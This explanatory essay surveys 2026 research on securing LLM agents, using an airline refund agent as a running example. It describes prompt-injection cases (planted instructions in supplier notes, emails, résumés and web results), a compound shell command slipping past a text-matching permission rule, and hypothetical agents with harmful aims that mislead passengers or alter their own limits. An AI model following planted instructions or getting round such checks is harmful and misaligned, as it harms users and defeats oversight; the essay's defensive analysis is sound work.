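Reading an agent's code doesn't show which checks are missing, so *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what 40 popular open-source agents ought to check with what they do check. The study found 496 *call sites*, the places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. One reply can serve several purposes, such as choosing a tool and adding a note to memory, so the study divides the replies into 917 typed outputs. Of these, 48% could determine what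 the program did next or run as code. In 73% of those cases, the output went only to the program or to other models, so no person saw it before it took effect.

To reconstruct the expected constraints, Weng and colleagues used four agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and gave each one different information:

1. The specification agent reads the call site and describes its job without copying the existing checks. The description has to remain true even if programmers replace the current prompt, schema and error handling.
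2. The derivation agent receives only this description and never the code. It lists the ways the job could go wrong and proposes constraints to prevent them. It keeps a constraint only if some concrete failure would occur without it, if it rejects no legitimate reply, and if the other constraints don't already imply it.
3. The extraction agent reads the code and lists the constraints that the program enforces, without access to the expected ones.
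4. The comparison agent matches the two lists and gives a verdict on each expected constraint.

Three of the researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgments. They assessed the expected constraints without seeing the code. This matters because someone who reads the code first tends to overlook the same things as its programmers.

The agents found 5,017 implemented constraints and 2,699 expected ones. The programs failed to meet 63% of the expected constraints, but only 15% were missing altogether. For another 39%, the program checked the right property but covered only some values, conditions or paths. For another 5%, the code permitted what the constraint forbids, and for the remaining 4% it checked too late or too weakly. For example, the research assistant STORM asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase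 "no" counts as approval.

STORM's problem is a badly written check, not an overlooked constraint, so the 63% overstates how often constraints are overlooked. The 15% may understate it. The voucher case, for example, would probably count as partial coverage because the refund cap already subtracts earlier refunds but not vouchers.

The presence of checks was also a poor sign that a call site had the right ones. Code checked something both before and after the call at 82% of sites, but only 5.3% of sites met all their expected constraints. The 5.3% figure partly reflects the overall failure rate, since a site with four or five expected constraints fails if it misses any one of them.

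Ten patterns account for 99% of the 1,697 gaps. The most frequent, with 330 gaps in 34 of the 40 systems, is "unchecked call inputs", where a program calls the model without first checking that the inputs are suitable. The airline would have this gap if it asked the model to propose a refund after the booking lookup had returned nothing. These gaps mostly affect reliability, and Weng and colleagues judged only 7 of the 330 exploitable. In a less common but more dangerous pattern, with 138 gaps, the program runs an action without checking that it was among those offered to the model. Of these gaps, 26 were exploitable. In one agent, JARVIS, the model chose a tool outside its list in all five test runs, with no attacker involved.

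Overall, 290 of the gaps were exploitable. For 114 of them, enforcing the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed the path to harm. These 114 gaps came from 60 underlying mechanisms, 38 of which caused the predicted failure in tests. The tests replaced each agent's usual model with a single substitute, so they show that the failures are possible but don't measure how often they happen.

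Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might have chosen somewhat different expected constraints. The method also finds only constraints that follow from a description of the job. If the description of the refund tool doesn't mention vouchers, the derivation agent has no basis for proposing a rule about them. Many of an airline's rules exist only in staff handbooks or employees' habits, so a similar study of the airline's agent could miss the most expensive gaps.

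### Conditions that code can't decide

Writing down the missing constraint doesn't always solve the problem. Weng and colleagues wrote small patches for the 38 mechanisms that had failed in tests. Every patch stopped the original attack, but only 23 closed the gap completely. Some of the other 15 needed a judgment about meaning that no fixed pattern could make, while others depended on a weak sandbox or on infrastructure that a patch couldn't add.

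Informed consent requires this kind of judgment. Suppose a passenger is unsure whether to cancel, and the agent tells her she can take the refund and rebook the same flight later at the same price. In fact, the fare has risen to $510. She cancels and clicks the button for a $320 refund. The governing layer can verify that she clicked, when she clicked, and that the amount matched, but no field records what she believed. The click is better evidence of consent than a search for the word "yes", but it doesn't show that her consent was informed, which is the condition the airline cares about.

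The airline can use code to check part of the condition. It could require the page to show the current fare next to the button, and the code could confirm this before accepting the click. She would then notice the error about the fare if she read the page. This wouldn't help with a misunderstanding nobody had anticipated, such as her belief that a refund for the outward flight leaves her return flight valid.

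An action can also be permitted without being what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they grant permissions to agents and surveyed another 115. They conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. A passenger who asks the agent to "sort out" her cancelled flight may have the right to a refund but want a seat on the next plane. Code can check the refund against her rights, but only her words show what she wants, and the model has to interpret them.

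### Permitted actions that do harm together

Suppose a passenger has a non-refundable ticket for $320. The airline has changed its timetable and lets affected passengers switch flights for free. The agent moves her to a flight where the only seats left at that price are refundable. She then cancels and receives $320. The flight change, the cancellation and the refund each satisfy their contracts, but together they turn a non-refundable ticket into cash.

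A rule about the order of actions could forbid this sequence once someone had noticed it. But an agent with 20 tools has 8,000 possible sequences of three calls, before counting different arguments, so the airline can't review them all in advance.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure involving data. A user asks her agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

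Their monitor records each tool call, its arguments and its effects, and tracks which files come from which sources. A new file inherits the history of everything that went into it, as it would with information-flow labels. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares this history with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The airline could track bookings in the same way and refuse a cash refund for any booking that descends from a non-refundable ticket. This one rule about the outcome would cover many different sequences of actions, though someone would still have to write it.

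Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor with two small open models. Without it, the agents caused a forbidden effect in 52 and 58 of 120 runs under attack. When the monitor blocked violations and unknown cases, this happened in 6 and 7 runs, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. In a separate test with scripted cases, the monitor detected 95% of the violations visible in a single call and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. Without the record of which file came from which, the 86% fell to 60%.

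The results depend on a complete record. When part of it was missing, the monitor detected only 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking unknown cases reduced completion of legitimate tasks to 77%. An airline that keeps its vouchers, bookings and payments in separate systems would probably resemble this situation more than the main test.

### Authority used on another's behalf

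*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

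Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had its own permission to write the statistics and the user's permission to write the output, but no way to specify which one to use. The code for the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became unsafe only when someone later gave the compiler access to the directory for a different purpose.

Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, where the user gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. The token both identifies the file and permits writing to it. The user had no token for the billing file, so he couldn't have passed one to the compiler.

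Like the compiler, the airline's agent serves its users with credentials that belong to the airline. The refund contract prevents the simplest misuse by checking that the logged-in passenger owns the booking. But suppose the airline adds a `refund_to` field so that passengers whose cards have expired can name another account. A passenger forwards an email containing a planted instruction, and the model follows it and fills in a stranger's account number. The request passes because the passenger owns the booking and may choose any account. She clicks a button that shows the amount but not the account, and the stranger receives $320 on her authority.

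*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy in terms of a set R of permitted pairs, each made up of someone who acts and a resource:

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

In its example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee can't access the salary database, but the agent can, and it uses its own permissions to answer. The definition covers a user who asks for too much, but not the refund to the stranger, because the passenger has the right to choose where her money goes. A check for that case has to establish whether she made that choice.

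*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and one from the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools a model can use, but none checks by default whether the account or amount in a call is authorised. In the paper's demonstration, an ordinary LangChain program accepted a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate, the paper's own control, refused the same call because the account wasn't on a list the operator had approved. The demonstration used a fixed call, so it doesn't measure how often models make such requests.

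A fixed list works for a merchant with one payout account, but an airline can't list every passenger's account in advance. It can follow Hardy's remedy and let the passenger enter the account number on the airline's own web page. The governing layer would store the number and give the model a token, such as `account_1`, that refers only to that account. A planted instruction could still make the model request a refund, but it couldn't change the recipient.

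Authority is harder to track when agents pass work to one another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who lets an agent read her inbox to summarise invoices. One message contains a payment request, which the agent forwards to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a request. The finance agent's governing layer would therefore need to receive the user's read-only limit with the task, as a checked field.

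### Words outside the contract

The contract lets the model choose its words, so it can't stop the agent from wrongly telling a passenger that her ticket is non-refundable. Xi's design deliberately leaves the wording to the model, and Mellafe Zuvic states that ScopeGate doesn't restrict text sent to the user.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent misleads them, by having 303 participants carry out realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had manipulated. In one task, participants chose the best applicant for a job, and a hidden note in one of the résumés biased the agent's advice. The participant made the decision and the agent only gave advice, so a check on side effects would have had nothing to stop. Across all nine scenarios, only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise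 risks from AI. The researchers designed the attacks, so the result doesn't show how often such deception happens, but it suggests that few people would notice it.

Warnings were not a reliable remedy. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because participants saw them as a sign of openness. They recommend warnings that interrupt the task and make the claim easy to verify. Code that inserts the fare conditions into the reply would therefore probably help the airline's passengers more than a general notice that the agent may make mistakes.

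### Approvals based on a wrong description

Many designs send difficult cases to a person, but that person may see only the model's account of the case. Suppose the airline's supervisors can approve refunds that the fare rules don't allow. The model writes to a supervisor that the airline cancelled the passenger's flight and that the booking record is out of date. In fact, the flight left on time and the passenger missed it. The supervisor approves a $320 refund, and the audit log shows a valid human decision.

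Hossain and colleagues tested how the information on the screen affects such decisions. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's original instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Information on the screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
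| Exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the combined effect may also have helped, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They had no expectations based on the agent's past behaviour and only 12 decisions to make, whereas a supervisor who sees one bad request in a thousand may stop reading carefully.

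Studies of everyday use suggest that people often approve agents' actions without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness alone doesn't seem to help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. In another group of 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. For instance, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains.

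Letting people write their own rules in advance might reduce this burden. Yan (2026) tested this approach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some approved each action separately, some relied on a model to review actions, and some set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

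The participants with their own rules blocked the least, 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which returned most decisions to them during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran under these rules. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which feature caused the weaker protection. But the result shows that a contract requiring human approval can be satisfied in every case while the approvals do little good.

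One response is to have the governing layer, rather than the model, write the approval text from fields the layer has checked. Hossain and colleagues do this by taking the tool, the file and the recipient from the monitor's record, and they repeat the check if the arguments change after the review. The supervisor at the airline would then read: "Flight departed on time. Passenger did not board. Fare non-refundable. Refund requested: $320." The model's explanation could appear below, marked as unverified. The official summary must not present asserted fields as facts, because the model could then use them to insert its own claims.

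This reply covers false statements about facts in the record, but not about facts the record lacks, such as the voucher. The passenger or supervisor may also still believe what the model wrote earlier in the conversation. A wrong summary carries more weight when it is official. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that people might trust a confident but mistaken summary, and haven't yet tested whether reviewers would catch one. Their statement also didn't help with harm that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the statement or the plain log.

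### Harmful aims within permissions

The failures so far don't require a model with harmful aims, but a model might have them because of its training or because someone tampered with it. The contract would limit such a model's actions without changing what it tries to do. The airline's agent could look for refunds that exploit the voucher gap and talk honest passengers out of valid claims. The budget would limit the refunds to $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year if nobody notices. The contract doesn't limit how much passengers lose by not making valid claims.

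The main argument for the contract here is that it works even if nobody knows the model's aims. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a check on the call treats a planted instruction and a hidden flaw in the model's weights in the same way, which is useful because detecting such flaws is still an unsolved research problem. The check also stays in place when the airline changes models. In a comparison of 27 models that he summarises, the cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average and the leading ones in 18.9%, with wide variation in both groups. An airline that switched to a cheaper model might therefore see many more bad requests.

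Weng and colleagues found 22 mechanisms that never caused a failure in their tests. In 15 of them, the model or the service running it had declined to produce the harmful value, but a different model might produce it.

Useful agents often need permissions too broad to restrict them much. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would prevent many leaks, but it would also block a user from booking through a small travel agency. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement. The commercial agents they examined tended either to interrupt users constantly or to let a model approve actions with little explanation.

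Even a narrow permission can be misused. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor can't prevent leaks to an authorised recipient outside the system if it checks neither the content nor the quantity of what the agent sends. For example, if the airline's agent is allowed to email hotels, it could still include one passenger's details in a message about another. To prevent this, the airline would have to inspect the messages too, which brings back the difficulty of judging free text.

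Which argument is stronger depends on the worst outcome that the permissions allow. For refunds, the airline can calculate the maximum loss and decide whether to accept it. It can't do this for the coding agent that maintains its website, because permission to edit and run code covers almost anything a programmer could do, including subtle damage that appears months later. For that agent, being able to undo actions may matter more than adding restrictions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues on granting agents more autonomy, over half of the responses included requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. The airline could have the coding agent work on a copy of the website and hold refunds for a day before paying them, which would give staff time to find problems that no contract describes.

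## Whether the governing layer itself can be trusted

The refund cap is only as reliable as the program that enforces it. Suppose a programmer at the airline types `>=` where the contract needs `<=`. The program still checks every refund, but it now approves refunds above the fare, refuses those below it, and logs each payment as authorised.

### The code behind the refund cap

For the refund cap, the trusted computing base includes stored data as well as code, because an error in either can break the guarantee:

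| Part | Possible fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | It reads "3.200" as about three dollars, but the bank's software reads it as thousands | The check approves one amount and the bank pays another |
| Checker | It looks up the wrong booking | The cap comes from a stranger's fare |
| Rules | They don't mention vouchers | The airline compensates a passenger twice |
| Refund tool | It ignores the amount and pays the whole fare | The bank pays more than the check approved |
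| Stored state | It doesn't show an earlier refund | The airline pays again |

The base also extends below the airline's own code, so designers who keep their own part small still inherit the rest. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full list of what their agent software relies on. They wrote it in Lean, the language that Garby and colleagues used for LLMbda and its machine-checked theorem. They trust Lean's proof checker and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, four helper programs including the version-control program Git, a set of web certificates, the model provider's interface, the records of who holds which permission, and the person who grants the first permissions. Anderson considered an operating system of his time too large to verify, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code.

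Simple code can contain serious faults too. When one Concordat agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. Sikaroudi reports that version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances. An agent with $100 that gave another agent −$50 would have had $100 − (−$50) = $150 left. The same version also kept running after a dollar budget was exhausted. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults and requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. A refund of −5,000 cents would likewise pass any cap, so the airline's refund contract also requires an amount of at least 1.

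A coding agent had a parser fault in March 2026. Its permission rules matched commands as text and missed some compound commands, in which one line runs several commands. For example, a rule might allow any line that begins with `git status`, which only displays information. That rule would also allow `git status && rm -r website`, which deletes the website. A check is safer if it splits the input into its parts, tests each part, and passes on only the parts it has tested.

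Both faults can cause harm without a language model. Ordinary testing can find such mistakes, but only if someone thinks to try a negative budget or a double command.

### Rules that a model drafts

Someone also has to write the rules, and an airline that keeps adding tools will need new ones regularly. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, give much of this work to a language model, but let a solver and human administrators check the result before it takes effect. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The procedure, published in September 2026, has four steps:

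1. The model reads the tools' descriptions, records of legitimate tasks and records of earlier failures, and drafts rules.
2. The solver, an existing program called Z3, looks for a case that the rules allow but a stated safety property forbids.
3. If it finds one, the model revises the rules.
4. When it finds none, administrators review the rules and the system freezes them.

Some rules limit each task to the tools it needs. Others always prohibit certain actions, or set conditions for doubtful cases, such as requiring approval when it is unclear whom a payment is for. While the agent works, ActGov describes each proposed tool call in a short record with fixed fields, and ordinary code applies the frozen rules to that record.

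The solver's question has this form:

∃ r, v: possible(r) ∧ policy(r, v) ∧ ¬safe(r, v)

The formula is satisfiable if there is a record r and a verdict v such that r can occur, the policy gives r the verdict v, and the combination violates the safety property. For the airline's itinerary emails, the record might contain the address's source (the passenger, the customer database or a web page) and whether the passenger has confirmed the address. These two fields allow six records. Suppose the model drafts a rule that permits an email if the address is confirmed or comes from the database, and the safety property forbids sending anything to an address from a web page. The solver will find the record "web page, confirmed", for which the rule permits an email that the property forbids.

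A person could check six records by hand. Thirty yes-or-no fields allow more than a billion records, which a solver can still cover without trying each one separately. But the solver can't determine whether the rule or the property is wrong. The airline would need to change the property to let a passenger have her itinerary sent to her hotel, but it would change the rule if it didn't trust its passengers' clicks.

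If the solver finds no such record, the frozen rules satisfy every stated property for every possible record. This doesn't show that the rules are the ones the airline wanted. The solver can't check the voucher rules unless someone states a property about vouchers, and a policy that refused every action would satisfy all the prohibitions.

The proof also assumes that the records are true. Code fills in some fields, such as whether an approval is outstanding, but a language model fills in others, such as the origin of a tool call's arguments, by choosing from a fixed list. If the model marks an address from a web page as coming from the passenger, the rules will work as proved, but the email will still go to the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues keep the model's task small to reduce such errors. They also assume that every action passes through the check, and that an attacker can't change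 the tools' descriptions or the rules.

### What the drafted rules achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 pairs of task and attack. AgentDyn is harder for defences because agents often have to act on legitimate instructions from outside sources. They used half of the pairs to build the rules and the other half to test them. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, with human review. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of the four models they tested as agents.

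| Benchmark | Rules | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Built for AgentDyn | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Built for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Built for AgentDojo | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Built for AgentDyn | 22.4% | 30.2% | 0% |

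With rules built for the same benchmark, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded on any of the four models. Without protection, only 3% to 11% had succeeded. On AgentDyn, the rate fell from 8.6% to 0.7%, or from about 24 successful attacks in 280 runs to about 2. The AgentDyn completion rates imply that the test covered all 60 tasks, so some of the test tasks had probably been used to build the rules.

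ActGov's advantage over other defences depends on the benchmark. Progent is an earlier system that limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. With this model on AgentDojo, Progent completed 81.6% of tasks when there were no attacks, more than ActGov did, and let through 0.8% of attacks. On AgentDyn, it completed only 21.7% of tasks.

The solver's proof that rules are consistent does not show that they suit the agent's work. The AgentDojo rules had passed both the solver and human review. When applied to AgentDyn, they stopped every attack but also blocked most of the legitimate work.

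The choice of drafting model also affected how useful the agent was, but it made little difference to safety, at least against attacks similar to those used in drafting. In a smaller test without human review, the agent completed 53% of AgentDyn tasks with rules drafted by DeepSeek-v4-pro, and 28% and 32% with rules drafted by two other models. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded with each model's rules.

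### How an agent can influence its own limits

Frozen rules can't change during a task, but the airline will have to update them when it adds a tool or changes its fares. If it drafts the new rules from logs of earlier conversations, the drafting model will read passengers' messages. An attacker could fill many conversations with claims that staff routinely approve refunds to other people's accounts. ActGov instructs its drafting model to use evidence from attacks only to remove permissions. The model may not follow that instruction, so the solver and the administrators are still the actual safeguards.

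Memory gives the agent a slower way to influence its own limits. The agent can save a note from a web page in March, and the model may treat that note in June as something the user said. Installing new tools is another way. If the agent can write its own, they might do things that none of the original tools allowed.

### Memory that needs confirmation

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets untrusted material into an agent's memory but keeps the main model from reading it. It permanently labels each stored item as trusted if the user typed it, or untrusted if it came from a web page, a file or any tool output. A second model without tools can search the untrusted part, but the main model receives only a *handle*, a name that reveals nothing about the content. This resembles Willison's pattern, extended over many sessions.

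One of their examples covers two sessions:

1. The user types the name and number of her dentist, Dr. Lee, and the agent searches the web for him. One of the results contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger.
2. PerMIT stores the results as untrusted. The main model receives a handle and never reads the instruction. When it asks for a summary, the summary is also untrusted.
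3. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email Dr. Lee's number to her sister and types the sister's address.
4. The main model asks for the dentist's contact details and gets another handle. It requests an email to the typed address, with the handle as the text.
5. The address passes because the user typed it. The handle stops the email, and PerMIT shows the exact text it stands for, along with its source.
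6. If the text is the planted instruction, the user rejects it and nothing goes out. If it is the phone number, she accepts it, and PerMIT sends the email and stores a confirmed copy for later emails.

The original value stays untrusted even after the user accepts it. Only the new copy counts as confirmed, and only for the tool named on the screen. Otherwise, accepting a phone number for use in an email could also authorise its use in a payment.

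Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. *Action integrity* says that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value she has accepted for that tool. *Reasoning integrity* limits how untrusted material can affect the main model:

D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

ρ₁ and ρ₂ are two runs with the same starting point, typed input and random choices, but possibly different untrusted material. D is everything PerMIT displayed to the user and everything she decided, and B is everything the main model did. If D is the same in both runs, B is too, so an attacker can influence the model only by changing something in D. Full noninterference would forbid even this influence, so the agent could never act on anything it had found online.

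Both theorems assume that PerMIT assigns labels by source, never changes a stored item and displays values faithfully. Action integrity also assumes that people intend what they accept. The proof does not rule out someone authorising the planted instruction by clicking "accept".

Confirmations also last longer than a user may expect. They cover a value and a tool, but not the task, the date or the other values in the call. If a passenger once confirms that a refund can go to her travel agent's account, the airline's LLM agent could send another refund there a year later without asking, even for a trip she booked herself.

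Lean has checked the theorems for a single user and for runs of any length. There are only written proofs for the full procedure for approving many items together and for the sharing of memory between users. The Lean check also can't show that an airline's installed software matches the model in the proof.

### How PerMIT performed

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text through one tool call and the text takes effect in a later session. They used four main models and several ways of deciding whether to accept requests at the confirmation screen. When a language model decided, no attack succeeded. Even when the system accepted every request, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, compared with up to 80% against agents with undefended memory. Much of the protection therefore came from hiding the text from the main model rather than from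 the confirmation decision.

The reported rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attacks per setting. If so, the true rate could be above 10% even where the reported rate is zero. The models that made the decisions also rejected between 8% and 32% of legitimate requests. Jiang and colleagues haven't tested an attacker who keeps adjusting the text until one of these models accepts it.

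Users can also share confirmed items. Once enough different users have accepted an item for a tool, new users can use it with that tool without confirming it again. If someone objects, promotion stops and a panel of later users settles the dispute. Under one set of assumptions about how often reviewers notice poisoned items, the chance of promoting one is at most 0.9% per attempt. In tests with up to 90 agents on telephone-company tasks, none of the 12 planted items reached the shared level.

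The filter also removed useful knowledge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents averaged 0.65 without shared notes, 0.80 with the 48 notes that passed the filter, and 0.88 with all 71 notes. These averages don't measure how dangerous the extra notes would be under attack, but an operator might want to switch the filter off to get the higher score.

### Tools that an agent writes for itself

In L3M, an agent that keeps repeating the same steps can write them as a program and use it as a tool. Eisenach and colleagues want such a program to save the model work without giving the agent new permissions. When an agent starts, L3M creates capabilities, which they call tokens, for the actions the agent may take, such as changing files in one folder or contacting certain websites. Every function that interacts with the outside world requires the matching token.

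A new tool goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes the program as a file in its own folder. This is an ordinary edit that L3M can undo, and nothing runs yet.
2. The program lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files. Its type prevents it from using any others.
3. When the agent next starts, L3M checks that the program has the required form and uses only permitted building blocks.
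4. L3M compares the list with the agent's tokens and offers the tool only if the tokens cover it.
5. Each time the tool runs, the code that carries out the action checks the token again, for example to see whether it covers this particular website.

If the airline's agent is allowed to read bookings but not pay refunds, it could write a tool that lists every cancelled booking that hasn't been refunded. It couldn't write a tool that pays those refunds, because it has no payment token and the build rules prevent other code from creating one.

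The third step is supported by a theorem that an admitted program names only building blocks on the permitted list. The theorem covers building blocks that the program names directly, and assumes that Lean processes the file correctly and that the code behind each building block is sound. Other theorems prove that an agent can't give itself permissions, and that an agent it creates starts with no more permissions than its creator has.

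L3M is most vulnerable when it checks a file, because it first has to load the file, which the agent wrote, possibly under an attacker's influence. Eisenach and colleagues state that they have no proof that loading a malicious file can't harm the computer. Their theorems cover individual checks, and they don't claim a safety theorem for a whole session.

A program can also do permitted things much faster than a model. L3M limits an agent's budget by counting calls to the model, but a program may need only one call to send a thousand permitted web requests. The airline's daily limit on refunds would have to count the refunds themselves.

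The permissions are secure only if the agent can't edit the records that hold them. L3M keeps these records out of the agent's reach unless someone grants the widest permission, `wild`, which includes a command line without a sandbox. The agent could then change its own permissions with one command, and only a review of that command could stop it. L3M also protects some other files, such as Makefiles, which contain build commands. A person has to approve each Makefile, and L3M stores a hash of the approved text so that any later edit cancels the approval.

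### Three questions at three moments

PerMIT and L3M each protect one governing layer. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) calls relying on a single layer "categorically insufficient" for safety. In its example, a carer tells a robot to visit three rooms, bring water where needed and not disturb anyone's rest.

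Before the robot moves, a check can compare its plan with the instruction and the home's rules. This check can reject a plan that enters a room during a rest period, but it can't detect that Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, because it lacks current information from the building. A second check that has this information can remove Room 15 from the plan. Neither check can establish that the robot won't hit a resident who later steps into the corridor, so a third has to monitor the robot as it moves.

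Bensalem and colleagues propose one layer for intent, one for the state of the environment and one for physical feasibility. Each layer has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee, and one layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption. For instance, the layer that controls movement assumes that the second layer has approved the area and set a maximum speed.

### Multiplying the guarantees

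Since models and sensors make mistakes, each guarantee holds only with some probability. Let U mean that the plan fits the user's intent and the rules, O that the environment is suitable, and F that the physical action is safe. The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

P(U and O) = P(U) × P(O given U)

Adding F in the same way gives the chain rule for all three:

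P(U and O and F) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

If the three factors are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the result is:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941

Out of 10,000 plans, 9,900 would fit the user's intent. Of these, 9,702 would also suit the environment, and about 9,411 of those would finish safely. About 589 of the original 10,000 would therefore fail at least one of the three conditions. If the three success rates are minimums, 0.941 is a lower bound on the share of plans that meet all three.

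Every requirement has to hold, so lowering any factor lowers the product. If the second factor fell to 0.80, the product couldn't exceed 0.80 even if the first and third layers were perfect. The risk also grows with the number of actions. If an agent took 20 independent actions, each with a 0.941 probability of being safe, all of them would be safe in only about 30% of sessions.

The chain rule holds even when the layers' failures are dependent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier results. An operator who knows only each layer's overall success rate can use a simpler bound. If the layers succeed in 99%, 98% and 97% of cases, their failures at worst never overlap and add up to 6%, so at least 94% of cases are safe.

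Bensalem and colleagues work through an example with illustrative factors of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, which multiply to 0.857. They also offer a formula that adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together to the simpler bound. They call the result a lower bound, but in their own table it is 0.830, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826. The formula overcounts by one each case in which all three layers fail, so it gives an upper bound, and an operator who relied on it would overestimate the system's safety.

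### Why the numbers are hard to measure

The usual way to estimate a probability is to count successes in many independent trials under constant conditions. If 300 independent runs show no failure, an operator can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 99%. But an agent's actions within one conversation depend on the same context. If the 300 runs came from 30 conversations with ten similar requests each, they might provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs.

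The layers can also fail for the same reason. If one language model both interprets the user's instruction and judges the situation, a misleading sentence could defeat both checks at once. An operator who multiplied the checks' separate success rates would then get the wrong combined success rate, either too high or too low. The chain rule avoids this error only if the operator measures the second check on plans that passed the first. This takes more data, especially when failures are rare.

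Even a good estimate of the success rates can become wrong when the airline replaces the model or a storm cancels half its flights, and Xi found that a provider can replace a model without telling the caller. Attackers change the conditions deliberately. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which leading models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their assigned area, and 71% when those requests were disguised. A success rate measured on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how a system will perform against an attacker who can choose the request most likely to make it fail. For these reasons, Bensalem and colleagues describe the formulas as a target for certification, and don't claim that anyone can certify a system with them yet.

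### Does "categorically insufficient" follow?

A check can't certify that the robot's surroundings are safe if it runs before the robot has any information about them. This part of the argument is sound, and it applies to software too. For example, an airline can't verify that a booking is cancelled before looking it up, or that a bank has paid the right amount before the receipt arrives.

It doesn't follow that three separate layers are necessary, because one program can check at several moments, as the refund contract does with conditions before and after the payment. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program is a three-layer system with hidden boundaries. But if every program that checks at three moments counts as having three layers, their claim that three layers are necessary is largely true by definition. They are more cautious in their appendix than in their abstract, and say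 they don't claim that single-layer certification is logically impossible under every definition.

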